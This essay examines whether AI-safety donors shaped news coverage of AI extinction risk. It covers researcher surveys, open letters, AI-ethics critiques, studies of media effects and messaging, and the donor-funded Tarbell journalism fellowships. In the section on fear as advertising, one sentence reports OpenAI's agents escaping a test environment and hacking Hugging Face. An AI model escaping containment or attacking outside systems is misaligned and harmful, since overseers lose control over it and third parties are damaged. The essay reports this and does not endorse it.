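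Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that when the 2023 results came out, headlines in January 2024 repeated the claim that researchers saw a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Grace herself concedes that this shorthand can mislead. Some respondents wrote in other catastrophes, and nobody knows how much of the 5% was for literal extinction.

A reporter could have found a very different headline in the same paper. Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents to what extent people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, and about 55% answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent". They also asked which dangers of the next thirty years deserved substantial or extreme concern. Respondents chose the spread of false information most often, at 86%.

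The 2022 survey came out in August of that year, but columnists seem to have taken it up only when AI coverage surged after ChatGPT's release. AI Impacts keeps a list of notable places that cited the survey. It includes nine press articles, five of them in the New York Times, and all nine date from 2023. The group chose the entries itself, so the list may omit early coverage. Still, the timing suggests that the donors' funding was not enough on its own to get the survey into the press.

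### Who replied, and how the questions pushed them

The most serious objection to the survey is that most researchers never answered it. After Grace (2024) presented the 2023 results in pictures in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a reader called lilly pointed out that many AI researchers don't seem worried. Lilly argued that these researchers may not have opened the survey and would have answered differently if they had.

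Grace's main defence is that people who declined the survey didn't know it would ask about extinction. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress", and extinction first came up on the third page of questions. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, which limits how many could have left because they objected to the questions. Of those who answered at least one, 95% reached the end. In 2022 she also tried invitations with different logos, including the logo of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about AI catastrophe for two decades. The response rates were much the same, though she admits this was not a careful experiment.

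Grace also looked at the respondents least likely to have taken the survey out of interest in the topic. Respondents said how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who answered "a little" or "very little", the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. Only 10.3% of respondents had given the subject "a great deal" of thought. She accepts that AI-safety researchers are probably more willing to take part, but there are too few of them to produce the median.

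This is the best evidence in the survey's favour, and it supports the 5% figure. It gives less support to the more striking claim that half of researchers give a 10% chance, or to the means, which a few very worried respondents can raise. It also cannot show what the 85% who did not respond think. An informal poll suggested to Grace that about 10% of non-respondents might have not responded because of their opinions, though she doubts the figure is that high. Other groups were underrepresented for ordinary reasons. Women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, while people who had studied in Asia also replied less often but were more worried.

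The framing of a question can also affect the answers. In an experiment that Grace and colleagues cite, it changed college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI by nearly six orders of magnitude. The graduates gave the low estimates after seeing examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning. This suggests that a researcher who answers 5% may mean only "unlikely, but not impossible".

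Grace replies that someone who believes in a one-in-a-million chance would type 0 or 1, not 5, and that researchers who have thought hard about the subject give similar or slightly higher numbers. People who already find the danger plausible are more likely to study it, which weakens her second point. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with AI-safety ideas were also the least worried, which could mean that learning about these ideas makes people worry or that worried people are more likely to learn about them.

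Grace calls the figures rough estimates and thinks their main use is to refute the idea that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. The surveys do refute that idea, but they are a poor basis for comparing the danger with the odds of a plane crash, because engineers can estimate those odds from thousands of past flights.

### The results published in September 2026

Researchers answered Grace's fourth survey in December 2024, and the results became public more than 18 months later. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. After removing people it had invited by mistake, the group analysed 1,580 replies.

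The median on the general question had doubled to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Combining the three extinction questions gives 1,489 answers, of which 51% put the chance at 10% or higher. The claim that columnists had stretched the data to make in March 2023 now fairly described the people who replied. However, a smaller share of those invited replied than before, so part of the increase may come from a change in who answered. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented too, because these companies now publish less in the venues where AI Impacts finds names.

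Portfolio gave its readers most of these cautions and then concluded that the current wave of news came from years of measurable expert uncertainty, not mere media panic. The surveys show that the worry predates the news coverage, but the coverage must also have had other causes, since the numbers had been available for years. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, drew the opposite lesson from the same survey. A quarter of respondents gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more, which he takes to mean that the field can't agree on anything.

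Worry about extinction also did not lead to agreement on policy. According to Portfolio, 34% would have been most optimistic with faster AI progress over the next five years and 34% with slower progress. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could write in anything. That study had a 4% response rate, according to Grace, and it asked a different question, since a person can think that extinction has a 10% chance and still spend more time worrying about deepfakes. Both studies reported real results, but a newspaper that quoted only the 3% would give readers a very different impression of the profession from one that quoted only the 51%.

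### The pause letter

In its open letter, the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Buterin's gift had given the institute plenty of money to promote the letter. Elon Musk, the institute's main funder before that gift, signed it, as did Tallinn, one of the institute's co-founders. Both men had given the institute money, so it had no need to pay for their support. A reader could fairly expect an article about the letter to mention that some signatories had funded the institute.

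Among the scientists, the best-known signatories were Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner in Montreal, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. Open Philanthropy, one of the donors, had paid for AI-safety research at Bengio's institute and Russell's research centre. But Russell published an argument about badly specified goals in 2014, two years before Open Philanthropy's grant to his centre, which suggests that the money did not create his belief. AI Impacts bases some of its survey questions on that argument. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who has no known funding from these donors, also signed.

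Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most heavily quoted people that spring, refused to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. He co-founded MIRI, which Open Philanthropy had supported for years. He wrote in TIME that countries which broke limits on computing power should have their data centres "destroyed by air strike", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. His disagreement with the letter suggests that the donors weren't handing out a common line.

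### One sentence from the Center for AI Safety

Two months later the Center for AI Safety, whose main funder was Open Philanthropy, asked people to sign a much shorter statement. It called for making the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". It proposed no pause, law or deadline, so people who disagreed about all of those could sign it. More than 350 experts and public figures signed, according to *Generative AI in Cybersecurity*.

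The signatories included heads of the companies building the technology. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* names Sam Altman of OpenAI, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind. Two of the three companies had financial ties to the donors, through Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI and Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic. But by 2023 OpenAI had a far richer backer, Microsoft, and Ibrahim worked for Google. A critic can still say that these executives had commercial reasons to sign, but that criticism concerns the AI industry's money and makes the safety donors less important.

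Geoffrey Hinton is the signatory who fits the accusation least. He shared the Turing Award with Bengio for work on neural networks, the method behind modern AI, and has no known funding from these donors. He had left Google that May and told the press about his fears before the statement appeared. He was already famous and had spent years earning money from the technology he was now warning about. Reporters could have quoted him even if donors had given the field no grants.

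The examples of Hinton and Wozniak refute the claim that donors bought the concern as a whole, but they are weaker evidence against the narrower claim that donors paid to amplify it. Open Philanthropy's money helped pay the Center for AI Safety staff who drafted the one-sentence statement, collected the signatures and took the list to the press. Without the statement, Hinton's view would have been one interview among many, rather than the first name on a list that newspapers could cover as a news event.

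An open letter is also coordinated messaging, but the signatories and the organiser act publicly under their own names. No evidence has emerged that Open Philanthropy wrote the sentence or chose who would sign. AI-ethics scholars objected to both letters for other reasons, and they could read the full text.

A letter, though, is much worse evidence of what experts believe than a survey, because it doesn't show what share of them agree. Nobody outside the Center for AI Safety can say how many people it asked, how many refused, or how many would have signed a statement calling the danger remote. AI Impacts' 2022 results include the 25% of researchers who put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero, whom a list of signatures would leave out.

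### What reporters did with the material

Reporters chose how much of the experts' uncertainty to include. In 2026 Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable. International Business Times quotes him adding that "nobody knows how to estimate it", but NDTV omits that remark and reports that he "says that there is a 10 per cent chance". Both outlets used the same interview, and the donors did not fund Hinton, so grants do not explain the difference.

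In the case of the surveys, the donors helped fund AI Impacts, which asked a question that would produce a striking number if the answer was much above zero. Journalists then chose the higher median, the larger sample and the shorter description. A newspaper like Joan Ferris's *Courier* could have printed this in 2023: "At least half of the AI researchers who answered gave a 5% chance or more that AI will cause human extinction or a similar loss of power. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, receives money from donors worried about AI, and 83% of the people it contacted did not reply." This is less vivid than the comparison to a plane whose engineers doubt its safety, but the survey figures it uses had been public since August 2022.

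## The AI-ethics critique and measurements of news coverage

AI-ethics scholars objected to extinction talk and the money behind it before either open letter appeared. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, lost her job at Google in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. In a Wired essay, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, she argued that rich effective altruists were setting the research agenda in AI. The essay came out on 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, so she was not reacting to the surge in coverage that followed. Gebru and her colleagues say less about the press than accelerationists do, and they blame different people.

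### What the scholars say about money and the press

"Research priorities follow the funding," Gebru writes. She lists seven backers of work to prevent an AI apocalypse, including Musk, Buterin, Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried, and traces the money to companies, universities and academic prizes. OpenAI started in 2015 with $1 billion promised by its backers. Anthropic had raised $704 million, most of it, she writes, from effective altruist billionaires. An AI safety workshop at NeurIPS advertised $100,000 in best-paper prizes sponsored by Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund, whose staff had just resigned.

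Her argument is about funding links and selection among researchers, and she doesn't accuse anyone of paying journalists. She documents the links well but has less evidence that they changed what researchers do. A large prize, for example, shows what its sponsor wanted, but not how many people changed what they work on to win it. She also groups investments with gifts, although Anthropic's backers received shares and so have a reason to want the company to grow.

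Gebru runs the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which replied to the pause letter three days after its publication. DAIR (2023) accused the letter of "fearmongering and AI hype" and of ignoring harms already under way, such as worker exploitation and data theft. Its only complaint about the press was that it was "dismayed" by the letter's "positive media coverage", and it did not suggest that anyone had paid for this coverage. It also objected to leaving decisions to academics who are "largely financially beholden to Silicon Valley", a description that fits the AI industry at least as well as the safety donors.

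Margaret Mitchell, one of Gebru's co-authors on the Google paper, came closer to an accusation about funding. She said the letter put forward "a narrative on AI that benefits the supporters of FLI", the Future of Life Institute, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Musk was one of those supporters. Mitchell's remark was about who benefits from the letter. That is easier to show than who caused it to be written.

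Gebru's longest treatment of the subject is a 2024 paper in the journal First Monday with the philosopher Émile Torres. Its title includes the acronym TESCREAL, for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. These are overlapping movements that expect technology to transform humanity or give great weight to the far future. Gebru and Torres argue that the effort to build artificial general intelligence, a system able to do almost any mental task, grew out of the Anglo-American eugenics tradition. They say the people building it use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to "evade accountability". They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead, because engineers can write safety rules for those.

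At a public event with Gebru, transcribed in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres said the acronym was practical because the same people kept turning up in several of the movements and spelling out every connection had become unmanageable. One example was the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose institute at Oxford shared offices for years with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Shared offices are good evidence that people knew one another and probably picked up one another's ideas, but they don't show that anyone agreed on a message for the press. We also can't determine whether AI is dangerous from the history of an idea.

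These scholars are most concerned about the companies' money. On its web page for the paper *The TESCREAL Bundle*, DAIR begins with big technology companies "throwing money" at AGI and cites a price of seven trillion dollars, which it attributes to Sam Altman. That is 14,000 times the half billion that Weiss-Blatt counted, although it is an ambition rather than money already spent.

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington who also worked on the Google paper, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at DAIR, brought the argument to a general audience in their book *The AI Con* (2025). They think that people who predict an AI apocalypse and people who promise an AI paradise both make the mistake of describing the technology as far more capable than it is and its arrival as inevitable, which helps anyone selling it. Bender and Hanna's main complaint about journalists is that too many repeat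 the companies' claims.

### Fear as advertising

Accelerationists see extinction talk as a threat to the AI industry, but AI-ethics scholars think it also helps the industry, because a product that might end the world sounds worth investing in. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, makes a similar point in *The AGI Mythology*, where it repeats a description of the term "AGI" as "central to their marketing efforts".

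Weiss-Blatt partly agrees with the scholars. Altman is her first example of "AI Panic Marketing" in *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, published in Techdirt. This part of her research doesn't help Sacks, because Altman is a company executive with a product to sell.

Both accounts could be right about different speakers. Altman's warnings may have made OpenAI look more valuable, but it is hard to see how Yudkowsky's talk of air strikes on data centres would sell anything. The advertising explanation is weakest for people who leave the industry. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned in a post that AI could end humanity and made headlines at top news organisations, according to Fortune (2026). The reasons Fortune's reporter suggested for the post's spread don't depend on donors or marketing. She cited the recent escape of OpenAI's agents from a test environment and their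 hack of the website Hugging Face, as well as worries about jobs and data centres, and Coxon's air of authority.

The two camps also disagree about regulation. DAIR wants rules that make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their systems produce. It even supported some of the pause letter's proposals, such as watermarks on synthetic media. Accelerationists would object to much of this as strongly as they objected to the letter.

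Gebru's institute thought that journalists were too kind to people who fear extinction from AI, while some of her opponents thought that journalists were too kind to her. *Robots Are Racist*, an article in Pirate Wires, a publication friendly to the technology industry, declares that there is no "AI ethicist" the press loves more than Gebru. It treats Yudkowsky with more respect, as someone who has at least thought about AI risk for a long time.

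The strongest reply to the scholars is about priorities. In June 2023 the editors of Nature told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" because AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* answers them with a basic rule of risk management: the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Gebru and her colleagues could accept that rule and still say that extinction from AI is unlikely enough to ignore. Their disagreement with the safety donors is therefore partly about how likely the disaster is, which information about grants cannot resolve.

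The scholars also make two claims that are easier to test: that extinction stories dominate AI news, and that these stories displace concern about present harms.

### How much AI news is about extinction

Whether extinction "dominates" depends on what is being counted. Suppose that Joan Ferris's paper, the *Courier*, prints 500 articles about AI in a year. Of these, 150 discuss some danger, and 30 of the 150 bring up extinction. The share is

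30 ÷ 500 = 6% of articles about AI, or 30 ÷ 150 = 20% of articles about AI's dangers.

If ten of the paper's 20 most-read AI articles are among those 30, extinction also makes up half of what readers remember. A critic who quotes the 50% and an editor who quotes the 6% would both be correct.

A researcher also has to decide which articles qualify. Tiku's article about student groups mentioned the AI apocalypse in its headline, but *Big bang, low bar* describes it as dismissive of the danger. A keyword search for "apocalypse" would group it with articles that took the danger seriously. Human coders can tell the difference, but someone has to check that different coders would classify the same article the same way.

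The evidence that extinction dominates AI coverage comes mainly from the first months after ChatGPT's release. In her Freethink essay, Weiss-Blatt cites a May 2023 Columbia University study that found journalists had depicted generative AI in extreme terms, both utopian and dystopian. Nick Diakopoulos, a communication scholar at Northwestern University, called this the "Hollywood-ification" of public understanding. The finding supports her complaint about science-fiction coverage, but it also concerns stories that were too optimistic. The usual source for the claim that alarming coverage emphasizes existential risk is Roe and Perkins's 2023 study of British headlines. Headlines are a poor guide to what articles say, though, because editors write them to attract readers.

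Broader research suggests the opposite. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* addresses Weiss-Blatt's argument directly and accepts that some journalists put extinction first. But it concludes from several studies that AI coverage is "anything but dominated by negative angles and critical voices" and that industry tends to lead it. Nieman Lab's version of the article includes a Canadian study that found few critical voices in the news. It also mentions technologists who complain privately about reporters obsessed with killer robots.

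*An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) measured industry's role in news coverage of AI, using 760 articles from six British outlets over eight months of 2018. Nearly 60% of the articles were about an industry product, announcement or initiative. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Musk's name appeared in about 12% of the articles. He ran technology companies and was also a donor, which makes it hard to separate companies from donors in his case.

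These results suggest that before ChatGPT, companies had much more influence over AI news than safety donors did. They don't cover the period afterwards, and according to the Nieman Lab article, most of the studies it covers are older than the boom in generative AI. Talk of extinction has also risen and fallen since then. In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, a Canadian research centre, introduced an interview in *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* by saying that people had moved on from the subject. Six months later Coxon was on his media tour, so a sample of coverage from either month would poorly represent the other.

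Weiss-Blatt returned to the question in 2026 with a review of ten studies of AI coverage. According to the summary in Reletter's *AI PANIC*, a listing of her newsletter, she then discusses organised creators and influencers, whom the studies miss. If she is right that much of the alarm now reaches people through online video, even a perfect count of newspaper articles would understate it. But the accusation that donors captured newsrooms needs evidence from newsrooms. A review of funded reporters alone, such as the Washington Examiner's review of Tarbell fellows' articles, can't provide that evidence either, because it doesn't show what share of all AI news those reporters write.

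The claim that extinction dominates AI news is therefore unproven, and for the years before ChatGPT it is probably false. A weaker claim, that extinction took up a large share of the AI stories people noticed in spring 2023, is more plausible.

### What extinction headlines do to readers

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the second claim on readers. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 different participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

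Hoes and Gilardi assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups read five headlines with short introductions. The first group's headlines were all about existential risks from AI, the second's were about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and the third's were about AI's benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

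Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how large their impact would be. If extinction stories distract people from immediate risks, those who read them should have rated those risks lower. The table gives the effects of reading the existential-risk headlines.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
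|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
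| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If none of the effects existed, 69 tests would still produce three or four p-values below 0.05 on average, so Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values upwards.

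The headlines made people slightly more worried about existential risk, by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5, or 7% of the scale's range. Concern about immediate harm mostly rose as well, and in the first experiment that increase was statistically significant. Perhaps a frightening story about AI makes people a little more worried about all of its dangers.

One result supports the scholars. In the second experiment, people who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, though the adjusted p-value narrowly missed the usual threshold. The third experiment, which was meant partly to check such findings, did not reproduce this one. Its estimate was +0.11, with a margin of error of about 0.29 points when calculated from the published figures, so the true effect among those participants was probably between −0.18 and +0.40. That range excludes a fall of 0.42.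 But half of the people in the second experiment were British and everyone in the third was American, so Britons may have reacted differently.

Participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so. In 2024, after a year of extinction headlines, they were still more worried about bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". The qualifier "automatically" is warranted, because reading five headlines in one sitting can't reproduce years of news, and the participants answered soon afterwards.

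### Newspaper space and grant money

Hoes and Gilardi measured attitudes, while much of the scholars' complaint is about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), which reviews the debate, makes this distinction. It accepts the experiments as evidence that individual readers are not distracted, but says they do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can leave documented harms in a "visibility gap".

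Both could be true at the *Courier*. Suppose Joan has time for 100 articles a year and spends ten of them on extinction, and one of the articles she drops would have exposed an algorithm that wrongly refuses people welfare. The *Courier*'s readers may still tell pollsters that biased algorithms worry them a great deal, and an experiment like the Zurich one would find no distraction, even though the people refused welfare never had their story told.

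Joan might equally have dropped ten articles about new phones, which is a reasonable guess if industry announcements fill as much of AI coverage as they did in Britain in 2018. The *Courier* might also have added pages, in which case she dropped nothing. To find out, a researcher would have to count articles about present harms at many papers over several years and see whether the number fell when articles about extinction increased. A fall in their share of coverage wouldn't be enough, because the share can fall while the number of articles rises.

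It is harder to trace whether grants for extinction research replaced grants for other work. Weiss-Blatt's half-billion-dollar total can't show this because it leaves out spending on bias and privacy. The answer depends on what the donors would have funded otherwise. Open Philanthropy also funds global health, among other causes, so money it didn't spend on AI safety might have gone to malaria nets rather than to an audit of a welfare algorithm.

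Gebru's argument that AI-safety funding diverts researchers is stronger than the argument that it diverts money. AI safety can gain money without another field losing any, but a student who chooses it because of a prize or a salary is not studying discrimination that year. Scholarships and university grants could therefore have drawn people away from work on present harms even if donors took no money from that work. Researchers could test this by following what applicants for those grants went on to study, but the results would not show that newspapers changed what they print.

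### Which warnings move people to act

People who share the donors' fears have found that warning of extinction is a poor way to win public support. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Two of the researchers work at the Seismic Foundation, which studies public opinion on AI, and they say early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act. The team wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each participant answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

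Jobs ranked first, and children also ranked high. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second to last in most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of six. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about their own death and respond more readily to dangers they can picture in their own lives. They note that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the two open letters, and that searches for "AI regulation" rose only in August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides involving chatbots.

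Because the method forces people to rank the messages, it can't show whether the lowest one persuades nobody or just fewer people than the others. Calling a message compelling is also much easier than signing a petition. Still, others who want the AI-safety movement to succeed, and so have no obvious reason to want the extinction message to do badly, have come to a similar view. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post by a technology founder on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls extinction the field's "least mobilising frame" and argues that concrete harms close to home are what move people to act. *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a Manifund funding request, proposed experiments comparing messages about job losses, AI warfare, surveillance and existential risks, because the movement was failing to turn passive concern into action.

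Weiss-Blatt reported on another study, *Which AI harms and risks will mobilize the public to act?*, under the headline "The Public Isn't Concerned or Mobilized by AI Doomsday Warnings". She took it as a sign that "doomers" were changing their message after years of extinction stories that "failed to resonate". The evidence supports her claim about mobilisation but is mixed on concern. Trippenbach and colleagues cite several polls in which about 60% of people say losing control of AI worries them, while in other polls most people think a catastrophe is unlikely.

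Her reading also weakens Sacks's argument, because if years of extinction talk failed to resonate, it can hardly have turned Americans against AI. Sacks could answer that the campaign also used fears about jobs and children, but then he would be objecting to much of what the AI-ethics scholars have long wanted newspapers to cover.

The studies give critics better grounds for a different suspicion, that donors could use coverage of present harms to build support for measures against extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues openly recommend leading with jobs and children because worry about them can create "policy demand" for measures against AI risks in general, including extinction. Parents have good reason to worry about chatbots, whoever funds the message. But if donors take this advice, counting mentions of extinction will no longer reveal their influence. A reporter paid by a foundation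 worried about extinction could spend a year writing about teenagers and chatbots, and every article would be counted as coverage of present harms.

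## The Tarbell fellowships and OpenAI's complaint to NBC News

By 2025, the Tarbell Center had placed fellows at large newsrooms, including Time, Bloomberg, the Verge and the Los Angeles Times. Their salaries came from AI-safety donors. Some of them wrote about chatbots and self-harm. In October 2025, Tarbell's fellow at NBC News wrote a story about OpenAI, and the company complained to NBC about who had paid the reporter.

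### The story and the complaint

During its lawsuit with Elon Musk, OpenAI had served subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, on nonprofits that criticised it. According to Futurism, NBC reported that at least seven had received them. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, one of these groups, recalled that OpenAI asked about every former employee, congressional office and potential investor his group had spoken to. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI-safety nonprofit Encode, received two subpoenas in early August, one addressed to Encode and one to him. *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) describes a viral post in which Calvin accused the company of legal intimidation. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, played down the subpoenas as routine fact-finding for the Musk case.

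The Future of Life Institute was among the critics that NBC's story mentioned. According to Tani's December 2025 report in Semafor, OpenAI's representatives privately pointed out to NBC that the institute helped fund Tarbell, which had paid the story's author. NBC then added a note to the story about the connection, without drawing attention to the change.

OpenAI is not known to have disputed any fact in the story. Tani wrote that the company objected to who had paid for the reporting, not to the reporting itself, and OpenAI declined to comment to him. Kwon disagreed with the critics about why OpenAI had sent the subpoenas but didn't deny that it had sent them. Calvin and Johnston also publicly described their subpoenas under their own names, so readers didn't have to rely on a Tarbell fellow for the basic facts.

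OpenAI was still right about the disclosure, which NBC should have printed from the start. The story presented the Future of Life Institute as a target of OpenAI's legal tactics, and readers could reasonably want to know that the institute had given money to the organisation paying the reporter. They had more reason to want to know because Musk, OpenAI's opponent in court, had been the institute's main funder until 2021. But nobody has produced an email, a draft or testimony showing that the institute or Tarbell suggested the story or saw it before publication.

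While Tani was asking people about Tarbell, the conservative Washington Examiner published an article on the center's donors and its fellows' work. The article mentioned NBC's disclosure but not the complaint that had led to it. Tani noted the timing in a passage about critics singling out Tarbell. A reader could take this as a hint that OpenAI or its allies had prompted the Examiner's article, but the timing alone is weak evidence of that.

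### Who chooses, pays and edits a fellow

Cillian Crosson founded Tarbell in 2022 after taking part in Charity Entrepreneurship, an incubator for nonprofits. The fellowship began inside Training for Good, an effective altruist organisation he had co-founded. His senior staff come from both journalism and the AI-safety movement, according to the Tarbell Center's September 2025 fundraising appeal. Leah Harrison, who manages newsroom relations, spent two decades at Bloomberg, and Sawyer Bernath, who runs operations, used to head the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative.

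The Tarbell Center has grown quickly and become more ambitious. In an earlier appeal, it hoped to support 1,000 high-quality stories at major outlets by 2029. By September 2025, its goal was 10,000 by 2030.

Applicants for the Tarbell fellowship class that starts in 2027 have until 22 November 2026 to apply, and then take a work test and interview with Tarbell, according to the Tarbell Center's *Fellowship*. Newsrooms then interview the remaining candidates, so an editor who takes a fellow is choosing from people Tarbell has already approved.

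The Tarbell Center says on its website that it judges applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment", according to the Washington Examiner. That is hard to reconcile with its call for applications for the 2025 class, which included the NBC fellow. In the call, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, the center wrote that its ideal applicants were "concerned about the potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence". It added that people who want to reduce those risks were neglecting journalism as a career, and that journalists could "drive engagement with specific policy proposals & safety standards".

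This is better evidence of selection by viewpoint than anything about the Horizon fellowships, where Open Philanthropy asked only for a shared interest in catastrophic risks, because a person who is concerned about a danger thinks it is at least partly real. But the call is not conclusive. Tarbell was addressing effective altruists, so it may have described the job in terms they would like, and it was describing an ideal applicant rather than setting requirements. Concern about "potential risks" could also mean concern about deepfakes. The center now describes the programme as open to people "interested in covering artificial intelligence", without mentioning concern.

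Tarbell also trains the fellows before they reach a newsroom. The full-time course now lasts three months, with guest lectures and graded assignments, and fellows then spend nine months as reporters. A rule against interfering in coverage does not apply to what the course teaches. In its 2025 appeal, the Tarbell Center listed journalists' scepticism about large-scale AI risks among the obstacles to good coverage, and blamed it partly on their not having studied the evidence. It wanted newsrooms to treat AI with at least as much urgency as climate change. The appeal was for donors, which may explain some of the emphasis, but it shows that the center has a view of AI's dangers and hopes more reporters will adopt it. The course's reading list would help show whether sceptics get a fair hearing.

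The number of fellows tripled between 2024 and 2026, and their pay also rose. The Washington Examiner counted the first two classes in the table below. The third figure comes from *Who Paid the Journalists Who Demanded Jensen Huang Resign?*, an essay by Amuse on X that is hostile to Tarbell, but the figure is close to the 20 fellows the center had said it planned for that year.

| Class starting | New fellows | Advertised yearly pay |
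|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 7 | Up to $50,000 |
| 2025 | 16 | Up to $50,000, later up to $70,000 |
| 2026 | 21 | $60,000–$80,000; senior reporters $90,000–$110,000 |
| 2027 | Not yet chosen | $75,000–$120,000; senior fellows $115,000–$135,000 |

Tarbell claimed 25 placements in total by September 2025. If each fellow counts once, the classes of 2024 and 2025 account for 23 of them, so the classes of 2022 and 2023 must have been small or mostly without newsroom placements.

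Once the placement begins, the host newsroom's editors supervise the fellow. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC News and Vox Media, which owns the Verge, told Tani that fellows take guidance from the outlet's editors, not from Tarbell, but none would discuss it on the record. The Washington Examiner, which was unsympathetic to the programme, also wrote that fellows' stories go through the same fact-checking as everyone else's.

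Hosts can also end the arrangement. Semafor took a Tarbell fellow in 2025 but ended the agreement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work. Tani disclosed this in his article but did not give the reason. The newsletter Understanding AI, by contrast, hired its fellow, Kai Williams. In *We're building a different kind of AI newsroom*, its editor told subscribers that their money now paid Williams's salary, which Tarbell had previously covered.

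Few editors had to make that choice, because Tarbell offered to pay for extensions of up to 24 months if both sides wanted one. Fellows know that Tarbell pays for the extensions, which gives them some reason to keep it happy. The job market adds to the pressure. By September 2025 only 42% of the programme's full-time alumni had moved into journalism jobs at leading outlets, while others were freelancing, had accepted a Tarbell-funded extension or had left journalism. There is no sign that Tarbell has used extensions to reward or punish coverage.

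The center has much more direct power over its own publication, Transformer, so Crosson's assurance that Tarbell never directs fellows' coverage does not apply to everything the center pays for. Transformer later called for Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, to resign. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* names Coefficient Giving as the publication's main funder and claims editorial independence from funders.

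### Where Tarbell's money comes from

Tarbell had received almost $26 million by September 2026, according to Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a page in a database of AI-safety grants compiled from public records. The table shows each donor's total and the amount given before 2026.

| Donor | Total to September 2026 | Share | Before 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy / Coefficient Giving | $23,100,930 | 88.9% | $6,290,930 | 75.4% |
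| Jaan Tallinn, via the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $2,110,000 | 8.1% | $1,303,000 | 15.6% |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | $593,334 | 2.3% | $593,334 | 7.1% |
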